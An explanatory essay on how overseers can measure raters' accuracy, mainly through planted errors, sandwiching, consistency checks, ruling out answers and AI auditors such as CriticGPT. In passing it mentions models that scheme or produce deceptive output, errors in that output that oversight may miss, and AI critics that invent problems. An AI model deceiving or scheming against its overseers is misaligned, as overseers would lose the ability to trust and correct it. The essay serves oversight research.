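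## Can hard questions be made whose answers are known in advance?

Overseers can write gold questions harder than any they could solve themselves, provided they have some advantage over the rater. For example, an overseer who plants an error in sound work knows where it is, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Overseers can also build a problem backwards from its solution, give raters less information or time than the people who wrote the answer key had, or wait for an event that reveals the truth.

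### Planted errors and problems built backwards

To plant an error, the overseer takes work that experts accept as sound and changes it, for example by reversing an inequality deep inside a proof. The overseer knows what changed, so they can test whether a reviewer finds that kind of error. The change must also introduce a real error, since some altered steps make no difference to the result. With programs, the overseer can easily confirm this by running a test that the original passes and the altered version fails. OpenAI's CriticGPT study also used planted bugs to train and test an AI code reviewer.

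Building a problem backwards from its answer relies on operations that are easier to do than to undo. A computer can multiply two 100-digit prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product is far harder. In calculus, the overseer can differentiate a complicated function and ask for the integral of the result. These items test whether a rater can work back to the answer, but they are biased towards problems that have a neat one. If the question is whether a function has an integral that ordinary functions can express, every item built this way has the answer "yes", and the overseer needs another source for the "no" items.

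Keeping only the difficult items is much safer with planted bugs than with keys that rest on a specialist's judgment. In the earlier example, keeping only the questions that a model missed raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 20%. If a test run has confirmed each planted bug, perhaps one key in a thousand is wrong, and the same filter raises that share to only about one in 200. The overseer can therefore keep the bugs that most reviewers miss and still trust the keys, which isn't possible with gold questions from easy tasks.

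### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions and arguments in which experts either confirmed the reasoning or identified what was wrong with it. Some of the errors were planted, and the rest are mistakes that language models made on their own or while arguing for a wrong answer.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | How people checked them |
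|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science, finance) | GPT-4 altered a step in an expert's solution | The researchers reviewed every altered solution |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate science) | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and specialists rewrote most of them | The specialists marked the first faulty step |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 put a bug into a working program | Tests confirmed the bug, and two programmers judged each program |
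| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4 answered exam questions, mostly ones it got wrong | Two doctors answered each question and criticised the model's reasoning |
| CELS (law, surgery, Lojban) | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three specialists reviewed every sentence |

The researchers built the questions about Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar, from answers they already knew. One program generated a valid sentence, a second confirmed its grammar, and the researchers paired it with a scrambled version. For Python650, they used only buggy programs that GPT-4 had failed to recognise as faulty. For the science questions, they asked specialists, most of them with PhDs, for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. This was hard, and in 19 cases the team changed the answer choices, most often because the specialist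 couldn't argue convincingly for any of the wrong ones.

Natural errors were harder to confirm than planted ones. The doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, yet each matched the exam's key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither doctor matched the key, so Recchia and colleagues marked those questions as unreliable. In CELS, the reviewers disagreed on 18% of the sentences. The programmers disagreed with each other, or with the original label, on only 32 of about 650 programs.

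In the version published at the AAAI conference, Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, the newest from May 2025, as critics. The models had to say whether a piece of work was flawed and then identify the error. The table gives the share of flawed items where the critic named the same error as the experts.

| Work to check | Best model | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
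| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |

The human figures are rough because the medical one comes from a single doctor and the surgical one from three doctors' majority view of only 39 flawed sentences. A language model also classified whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which may have favored some styles of explanation. But when Recchia and colleagues read the failures, they saw that models and people often missed bad reasoning that led to a correct conclusion, which fits the third row. A rater makes the same mistake by approving a proof because the theorem is true.

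Some models could tell that a solution was flawed but not say why. GPT-4o did about as well as two other models at sorting the science solutions into correct and flawed, but worse at identifying the errors. An overseer should therefore also ask raters to name the error. Someone guessing at random will be right half the time about whether a ten-step solution is flawed, but will pick the faulty step only one time in ten.

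### Withholding what the key writers had

An overseer can give the rater less information or time than the people who write the answer key, instead of making the work itself harder. For example, the key writers might read a whole report while the rater sees only a summary, or they might have a day while the rater has ten minutes. The overseer trusts the key because its writers worked under better conditions. The question tests how well the rater judges with limited information or time.

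AI researchers use this idea in a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who grade the results only at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this design with users who can't fully specify or check the software a model writes, and an expert evaluates that software.

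Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of live experts. One group answered exam questions from specialised fields. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each, though the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, participants got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. Published estimates for experts are 90% and 93.5%. When participants could consult an unreliable chatbot, they got 75% and 77% right, about ten points above the chatbot's best results.

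Such items have a weakness as a test for confidently wrong raters, because the participants were not overconfident on average. Working alone, they were on average 54% confident on the exam questions and 38% confident on the stories, slightly below their accuracy. Someone who has read a quarter of a story knows that they haven't read the rest, but a rater with a misconception about a proof has no such warning.

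Time limits also reward speed. In each group of five, one person working alone scored far above the others, with 84% on the exam and 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results because the design needs participants who lack something the model can supply. They suspected that the one who scored 89% was a very fast reader. An overseer hiring raters would want to keep such people, but fast readers aren't necessarily good at judging work they have time to finish.

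Sandwiching may be more useful for testing an overseer's checks than for testing individual raters. An overseer could give general raters questions that specialists can answer, choose the best raters by agreement or confidence, and only then look at the specialists' answers. If the checks pick the wrong people, the overseer finds out before relying on those checks for questions with no answer key. The raters shouldn't see any answers during this test. Bowman and colleagues revealed the answer after every question so that participants could learn what worked, and they list this as a limitation of their experiment because real supervisors of hard work won't get that feedback.

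### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes nobody knows the answer when the rater judges an item, but a later event reveals it, such as a biopsy of a suspicious mole. These items test prediction, so a good rater can get one wrong through bad luck.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a study of this kind, based on experiments in which companies randomly show visitors one of two versions of a web page and see which produces more sales or sign-ups. Fifteen practitioners tried to pick the winners from the pages alone. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 with one another but about zero with the real outcomes. Someone who checked only the agreement among them would have seen a moderately consistent group of experts and missed that they couldn't do the task. The sample was small, and the preprint comes from Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of these experiments and so benefits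 when people do badly.

Outcomes can also make poor answer keys. The company's main source of outcomes was a marketing agency's case library, and 44% of the recorded winners came from tests that found no statistically significant difference between the pages. The typical p-value among these was 0.13. If any size of difference had been equally plausible beforehand, such a winner would be the worse page about 6% of the time. If real differences are usually no bigger than the test's standard error, the figure is about 14%. Dooskin also suspects that the agency's choices and the AI's predictions reflect the same folk wisdom about web design. The AI did agree slightly less with the outcomes when only significant tests counted, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

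Outcomes also arrive late. If a treatment takes five years to succeed or fail, an overseer can use the result to learn which raters were right five years ago.

### Fictitious weapons at the airport

Airports have planted errors in real work for many years. Security officers almost never see a real bomb, so a system called threat image projection adds recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictitious. An officer's hit rate is the share of fictitious items they find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many European airports, officers whose hit rate is below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

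Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling a lot of data for each officer and using a large library of representative items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, worked out how much data an airport needs, using almost 1.2 million projected images and 728 officers over four years. They split each officer's results into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed across officers. From this they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

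reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the first six months, 93 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal when somebody's job depends on the score, required 357 images. By the same formula, 20 images would have given about 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in scores would have been due to chance.

The test became less informative as officers did better on it. By the last six months, hit rates were so high that they differed little between officers, and reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had just learned to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest items once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

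The researchers compared officers' scores on projected images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found 79% of these items. An officer whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of finding an item, which corresponds to finding about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger study is the best evidence that planted items can be used to distinguish better inspectors from worse ones.

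Officers found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so the scores were less useful for estimating how many real threats officers catch. An item's difficulty also mattered more than the officer's score. By the study's estimates, an officer who finds 90% of the simplest covert items would find about 52% of the most complex. Hindsight may explain part of that gap, because the airport's team reassessed each item's difficulty after discussing the result.

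### When planted errors look planted

Some projected weapons are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 projected images, and estimated that 34% contained a visible artifact or an unrealistic scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Officers could raise their scores by looking for these signs instead of for weapons. Similarly, a rater could find an error planted in a proof by looking for a line that doesn't match the notation around it, instead of checking the reasoning.

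Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planting flaws is somewhat artificial, and that the mix of errors may differ from the mix in a deceptive model's output. This matters most when an overseer uses planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose a rater finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 40 natural ones. The planted errors can't show whether natural errors are equally easy to find, in which case there were 50 and the rater missed 10, or half as easy, in which case there were 100 and the rater missed 60.

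Planting many errors can also change how people work. Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so raters who know that a third of the test items are faulty will probably look harder than they would on a job where one in fifty is. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates whether inserted targets make people better at finding rare real ones. If so, planting errors during ordinary work would both measure and improve it. But immediate feedback may make the work worse. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may wrongly treat a bag as safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat.

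People who plant errors can copy mistakes they have seen and invent others, but they can't deliberately plant a misconception they hold themselves. Naturally occurring errors, from models or people, help with this only after somebody has recognised them as errors.

### Detection rates need false-alarm rates

A rater who rejects everything will find every planted error. Buser and colleagues had no data on how often officers wrongly reported a threat, because the system stored only total rejections, many of them for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles. An officer could therefore have had a high hit rate partly because they rejected more readily.

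Suppose one rater rejects 90% of flawed proofs and 10% of sound ones, while another rejects 95% of flawed proofs and 40% of sound ones. In a batch of 100 proofs with ten flawed ones, the first rejects nine flawed and nine sound proofs. The second rejects nine or ten flawed proofs and 36 sound ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from readiness to say "yes", measures skill as

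d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first rater scores 2.56 and the second 1.90, although the second has the higher detection rate.

To measure false alarms, the overseer needs work known to be sound, which can be harder to get than flawed work. In Python650, the programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that had reached the right verdict about a program. If an overseer had treated all of those arguments as sound, a perfect reviewer would have appeared to raise a false alarm on half of them. Recchia and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis.

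Asking raters to mark the faulty step makes this easier. The overseer can give some raters the altered version and others the original, and compare how often each group marks the step that was changed. The overseer only needs to know that this step was sound before the change, even if the rest of the work contains mistakes nobody has noticed. Some airport systems instead show complete, prepared images of bags, including harmless ones. This lets the airport count false alarms and remove unrealistic images in advance. Hofer and Schwaninger found that scores for checked baggage, which used such images, were more reliable than scores for cabin bags.

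### Questions nobody has answered

All these methods require someone who already knows the answer or an event that reveals it. A mathematician can plant an error in a proof that experts understand, but can't use this method to write a test question about whether an open conjecture is true. Choosing which cases to include can narrow the range of questions further. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which twelve experienced teachers rated videos of lessons and then saw AI scores, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers excluded cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. These exclusions made the answer key more trustworthy, but removed the kind of case in which an overseer most needs to know how good the raters are.

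Much research depends on judgments that experts dispute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. An overseer can plant a wrong number in the report of such an experiment and see who notices, but planting a subtly wrong judgment of the experiment's relevance requires knowing the right one first.

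Researchers who use sandwiching hope to get past this limit by practising. Bowman and colleagues want methods of supervision that work on the first attempt, before any expert checks the result, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. A long record of such successes would be good evidence that a method will work on the next similar task. Relying on it where no expert could check the result would still mean extrapolating beyond what anyone has measured.

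## What can be checked without knowing any answers?

An overseer who has no right answers can still compare a rater's judgments with each other. If a rater scores the same proof 9 out of 10 in March and 3 in June, at least one of those scores is wrong. Unlike a comparison with colleagues, this check doesn't penalise an expert for disagreeing with the majority.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

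The best-known measure of this kind is the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which Weiss and Shanteau introduced in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that an expert must do two things: respond differently to different items, and respond similarly to similar ones. To measure both, the overseer has a rater score each item at least twice and calculates

CWS index = variance between different items / variance between repeated scores of the same item.

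If the rater scores *n* items *m* times each, the numerator is m · Σ(item's mean − overall mean)² / (n − 1). The denominator is Σ(score − item's mean)² / (n(m − 1)), summed over every score. Suppose two raters each score four proofs twice.

| | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C | Proof D | CWS index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rater | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 7 | 8, 8 | 13.3 |
| Erratic rater | 0, 4 | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | 6, 10 | 1.7 |

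Both raters give the proofs average scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the numerator is 13.3 for each. The denominator is 1 for the steady rater and 8 for the erratic one. A rater can't get a high index by giving every proof a 5, because the numerator would be zero. Scattering the scores widely doesn't help either, because it raises the denominator as well as the numerator. On a long test, random scores give an index of about 1.

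Researchers have tested the index on tasks where they knew the right answers. In one experiment, 20 students added or multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads after seeing them for three to five seconds, and each pair came up twice. The rank correlation between the students' CWS index and their accuracy was 0.46. In another, 12 experienced golfers putted at a target from distances of 1.2 to 1.5 metres. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, without using the target's position, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.68. The golfers' agreement with the group's average correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89, as one would expect when most of the group is competent.

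Other evidence is less favorable. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The index was unrelated to flight experience, and the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. An overseer would want a test of expertise to tell pilots from geography students, but experience doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the pilots may have judged no better than the others.

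Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, studied "superforecasters", people already known to be accurate because they ranked in the top 2% of participants in tournaments for predicting world events. They measured consistency and discrimination separately by asking participants to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" in statements about different events. Superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. Accurate people therefore tend to pass such tests, but an overseer needs to know whether people who pass are accurate.

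### A rater who scores by length

Suppose the four proofs are 2, 4, 6 and 8 pages long, and a rater gives one point per page. The rater gives the same scores both times, so the denominator is zero and the index is infinitely high. If the proofs get worse as they get longer, this rater has ranked them exactly backwards.

Weiss and Shanteau accept that someone can score high on the index by consistently responding to an irrelevant feature, and that a high score doesn't guarantee that the person did the task correctly. They describe the index as only "a partial definition of expertise".

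The problem may be worse when the work is hard. A careful reader of a difficult proof will sometimes notice different things on a second reading, while a page count stays the same. In the example, the index therefore ranks the page counter above the steady rater. If the overseer rewards a high index, raters also have a reason to adopt a simple rule. Payment schemes that reward truthful reports without an answer key don't remove the problem, because a rater can honestly believe that longer proofs are better.

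### What changed answers reveal

Experts sometimes contradict themselves when they judge the same case twice. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case differed by more than 10 percentage points 38% of the time.

In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) examined two larger sets of repeated judgments. In the first, 102 radiologists each judged 46 or 58 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, without knowing that they would see any of them again. The typical radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. In the second, 13 specialists judged 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and typically changed 13%.

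These figures set a minimum for the error rate, just as disagreements between two raters do. A radiologist who changes 21% of the diagnoses must be wrong at least 10.5% of the time on average.

But the true error rate was much higher, averaging about 30%. The typical radiologist was right on 72% of the repeated mammograms the first time and 68% the second. Combining these medians suggests, very roughly, that a typical radiologist made the same mistake twice on about 20% of the mammograms. Looking for changed answers would have missed these repeated mistakes, which made up about two-thirds of the total. For the spine X-rays, the same calculation gives just over 40%. All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so the mammogram figures cover only false alarms.

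Litvinova and colleagues explain why so many mistakes repeat. They use Koriat's model, in which a person samples a few cues and chooses the answer that most of them favor. If the person has a chance *P* of being right about a case and samples afresh the second time, then

chance of changing the answer = 2P(1 − P).

The predicted chance that a person changes their answer is 50% for a case they get right half the time, and 18% for a case they get right either 90% or 10% of the time. Raters should therefore be as consistent on misleading items, which they usually get wrong, as on easy ones. The mammogram data fitted this prediction well. The more the radiologists disagreed about a case, the more likely each was to change their own diagnosis later, whether the majority was right or wrong. The spine data showed a similar pattern but included few cases that most specialists got wrong.

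Litvinova and colleagues also found that how often experts changed their answers varied much more from case to case than from expert to expert, before adjusting for how much experts disagreed about each case. Overseers comparing raters' consistency should therefore give them the same items. Otherwise, a good rater with ambiguous items may look worse than a poor rater with clear ones. Changed answers may be more useful for finding items that need a specialist than for finding bad raters.

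Litvinova and colleagues suggest that experts judge cases they feel unsure about a second time and keep the answer they are more confident in. They see little benefit in repeating confident judgments, because people rarely change them. Repeat tests are therefore least likely to catch mistakes that raters are confident about.

### Checking whether judgments fit together

Repeating an item works only if the rater doesn't remember it, and someone who spent three hours on a proof may recognise it months later. The overseer can instead ask a different question whose answer is logically tied to the first. A rater who accepts "this proof is correct" in one batch and "this proof contains an error" in another has made at least one mistake.

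When raters give probabilities, the overseer can measure how inconsistent those probabilities are. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which 58 students rated four related statements on each of 60 topics. In one set, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The two men can't both have been first, so the probability that either Armstrong or Aldrin was first must equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

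Suppose a rater gives Armstrong 70%, Aldrin 20% and "one or the other" 60%. The first two add up to 90%, so the answers are 30 points out. To find the nearest consistent set, the overseer moves each answer by 10 points, to 60%, 10% and 70%. Collins and colleagues measure incoherence as the distance between the original and adjusted sets:

incoherence = √Σ(original probability − adjusted probability)².

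Here it is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17.

The adjustment makes the answers more accurate even if the overseer doesn't know who walked on the moon first. If it was Armstrong, the true values are 1, 0 and 1, and the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.29 to 0.26. If it was Aldrin, the sum falls from 1.29 to 1.26, and if it was neither, from 0.89 to 0.86. The improvement is always 0.03, the square of the incoherence. But a rater who gives Armstrong 5%, Aldrin 90% and "one or the other" 95% is consistent and needs no adjustment, despite strongly favoring the wrong man.

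An overseer can also give more weight to people whose own answers fit together. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which this improved a group's combined answers by more than 30% compared with a simple average. Collins and colleagues also found improvements, but say the weighting sometimes made the answers worse, especially when it strongly favored the most coherent people. Coherence on one task only weakly predicted accuracy on another, so consistent answers about the moon are weak evidence that someone can judge proofs.

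Collins and colleagues warn that the method works less well when raters can easily make their answers coherent. For example, a rater who sees a claim and its negation one after the other can subtract the first probability from 100%. Spreading related questions across several batches makes this harder, although a rater who keeps notes could still do it.

Researchers have used the same idea to test AI systems whose answers people can't verify. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. They could show that something was wrong in both cases without knowing the best chess move or the right legal decision.

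An overseer could adapt these checks to human raters by renaming the variables in a proof or padding it with harmless repetition. Neither change affects whether the proof is valid, so the verdict should stay the same. Padding would expose a rater who scores by length. But to use such a check, the overseer has to suspect a particular bad habit and know that the altered feature is irrelevant. The check also misses a rater who has misunderstood a theorem, because they will make the same mistake on both versions.

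### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Specialists can rule out wrong answers even when none of them knows the right one. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

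Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the overseer knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the overseer knows one wrong option and checks whether the AI system chose it.

Because the overseer picks specialists at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. A system that gives a wrong answer will therefore have chosen the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1). If *s* is the share of these questions on which it chose the ruled-out option, then *s* should equal (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1), so

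estimated accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)s.

With five options and *s* = 6%, the estimate is 1 − 4 × 0.06, or 76%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. With *q* = 94%, this also gives 76%.

The method is weak because each question provides little information. At 76% accuracy with five options per question, the overseer needs about five questions with one ruled-out option each to get the precision of one question with a known answer. On a 20-question test, one extra match with a ruled-out option lowers the accuracy estimate by 20 percentage points. Even with 500 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

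Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the known answers to generate the ruled-out options, then compared the formula's estimates with the accuracy they calculated from all the answers. They used 300 ruled-out options per run, except on GPQA, where they used 120.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the full key | Average estimate from ruled-out options | Standard deviation across three runs |
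|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 12.5 points |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 1.5 points |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 3.8 points |
| MATH, answered directly | 44.2% | 48.4% | 10.8 points |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% | 2.8 points |

The averages are close to the full-key results, but single runs on MMLU-Pro and on MATH without reasoning could be far off. Yin and colleagues got steadier results by combining the estimate from ruled-out options with one from some ordinary answer keys, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. An overseer with a few gold questions could do the same.

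They also tried a task closer to the intended use, in which a model assigned Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. The method was very imprecise on the original small dataset because there were so many options and the model's accuracy was low. It estimated 11% accuracy where ordinary labels gave 19%, and the standard error within a run averaged 16 points. On a larger version with 3,269 reports, the method estimated 27% and ordinary labels gave 22%. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues used scores from ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise a model's work. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

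No specialists took part in any of these experiments, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably real specialists can rule answers out. The formula multiplies specialists' mistakes, so even a few matter. Suppose there are five options, and specialists fail to recognise a case from their own field 20% of the time. About 5% of the ruled-out options will then be right answers. If these failures are unrelated to the rater's mistakes, a rater who is right 76% of the time will appear to be right only 63% of the time.

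The method scores AI systems, so using it on human raters would extend it. The arithmetic would be the same for a rater who chooses one of five diagnoses, but the overseer would need several hundred judgments from each rater. The overseer also couldn't let specialists choose which option to rule out. They would probably pick the most obviously wrong one, which hardly any rater would choose, so even poor raters would look almost perfect. Shared misconceptions would remain a problem, because a specialist who wrongly claims a case for their own field puts a false answer into the key.

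Many judgments about AI output have only two options, such as whether a proof is valid. Ruling out one option reveals the answer, so a person who can do that doesn't need the method. The overseer would have to reframe the question as one with more than two options. In an example from Yin and colleagues, nobody knows what caused a software failure, but the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the bug comes from their part. An overseer could similarly ask raters which of five sections of a flawed proof contains the first error, and have a different specialist examine each section. This works only if each section makes sense without the others.

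### When the overseer can't see the difference

Somebody still has to be able to tell a wrong option from the right one. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) states the general limit that if two inputs look identical to an overseer, any judgment based on what the overseer sees must be the same for both. In symbols, if *P(x)* is what the overseer perceives of item *x*, and the verdict is a function *g* of that perception, then P(x) = P(y) implies g(P(x)) = g(P(y)).

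Suppose an overseer can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Mia approves the sound proof and rejects the flawed one, while Tom does the opposite. If the overseer grades them by reading the proofs, he has to judge both proofs the same way, so Mia and Tom get the same score, although she is right twice and he is wrong twice. If they repeat their verdicts a month later, they will also be equally consistent and equally good at telling the proofs apart. Mahran similarly points out that an AI system must be able to tell two items apart to answer both correctly when the right answers differ, but that this ability doesn't guarantee the right answers.

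Mahran's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. The limit follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't depend on the paper's more ambitious results. It is less clear how well the definitions fit people. In Mahran's model, an evaluator either can or can't distinguish two inputs, and this ability stays fixed. But a human overseer may have a vague feeling that something is wrong with a proof, or may learn to see the flaw after a week of study.

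Despite the limit, the overseer can also use outside information, such as their own record of a planted error. In Mahran's model, adding another reviewer helps only if that reviewer can distinguish items that the existing reviewers can't. A cardiologist and an oncologist can therefore distinguish more items together than two cardiologists who notice the same things.

People can't find their own blind spots by examining items one at a time, because they have no reason to look for a difference they can't see. Mahran's model treats two items shown side by side as a new input, and an overseer may notice a difference between them that separate readings would miss. When a rater approves one proof and rejects another that looks equally good, the overseer could put the two side by side and ask the rater to point to the line that explains the different verdicts. If the overseer can verify that the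 line is false, they no longer need to rely on the rater's record for that proof.

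## Can an AI auditor catch what human raters miss?

An AI auditor checks raters' judgments after they make them. Suppose a rater has approved a program. The auditor reads the program and names a specific flaw, such as a line that fails on certain inputs. A person then checks that flaw without reviewing the whole program, and overturns the approval if the flaw is real.

### Checking a flaw instead of the whole work

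OpenAI trained an auditor of this kind, CriticGPT, from GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a function ChatGPT wrote that was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, and CriticGPT's critique was that files in a folder with a similar name would pass. Noticing this takes some experience with security, but anyone can confirm it with one test, because "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" begins with "/safedir" but lies in a different folder.

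Other objections are harder to check. CriticGPT made several comments on a short encryption program, and McAleese and colleagues note that at least one describes a problem that doesn't exist. A reader who doesn't know the encryption library would struggle to tell which. To check an objection such as "this proof never deals with negative numbers", someone has to reread the whole proof, since the missing case could be anywhere. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that real mistakes can also be spread over many parts of an answer, and that the CriticGPT research dealt only with errors that someone can point to in one place.

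False objections waste the checker's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer, which they want to raise objections that score highly on

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real flaw saves ten hours, and each false alarm wastes an hour beyond the time spent checking it, because people start to ignore the auditor. If checking takes one hour, an objection is worth raising when it has more than an 18% chance of being right. If checking takes six hours, the chance must be above 64%. To be worth using, an auditor therefore has to be right more often when the work takes longer to check.

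### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

To train and test CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF to write critiques that would rank highly.

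For comparison, contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed code with planted bugs themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular code libraries or the bugs were hard. They accept that some people could surely beat the models.

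Planted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's natural ones and harder for people to find, so the researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs that a rater had already spotted. On these, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% on planted bugs. Preference is an indirect measure, since people may like a critique that is wrong. The natural sample also excludes bugs that raters missed, which are the ones an overseer most wants an auditor to find.

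Some evidence about missed errors comes from ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT named a problem in one of these answers, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases thought the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference comes from CriticGPT picking out doubtful answers, which is useful in an auditor. But the critiques may also have led some reviewers to lower ratings unnecessarily, and there was no answer key to check how often this happened.

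CriticGPT invented problems and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments but less often added any. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. Other contractors preferred them to the critiques people wrote alone 60% of the time.

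McAleese and colleagues also tried a harder task with known answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early critic model did not help significantly. The researchers suspect this was because the critic had only one attempt to find the bug, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such problems. Giving the critic more computing might help, but they didn't test this.

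### What newer auditors find

CriticGPT judged short pieces of code by reading them. Trębacz and colleagues let a newer reviewer search the whole codebase and run programs, and it then found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is a rough guide to how many comments were right, because a programmer may ignore a good comment or make a needless change after a bad one.

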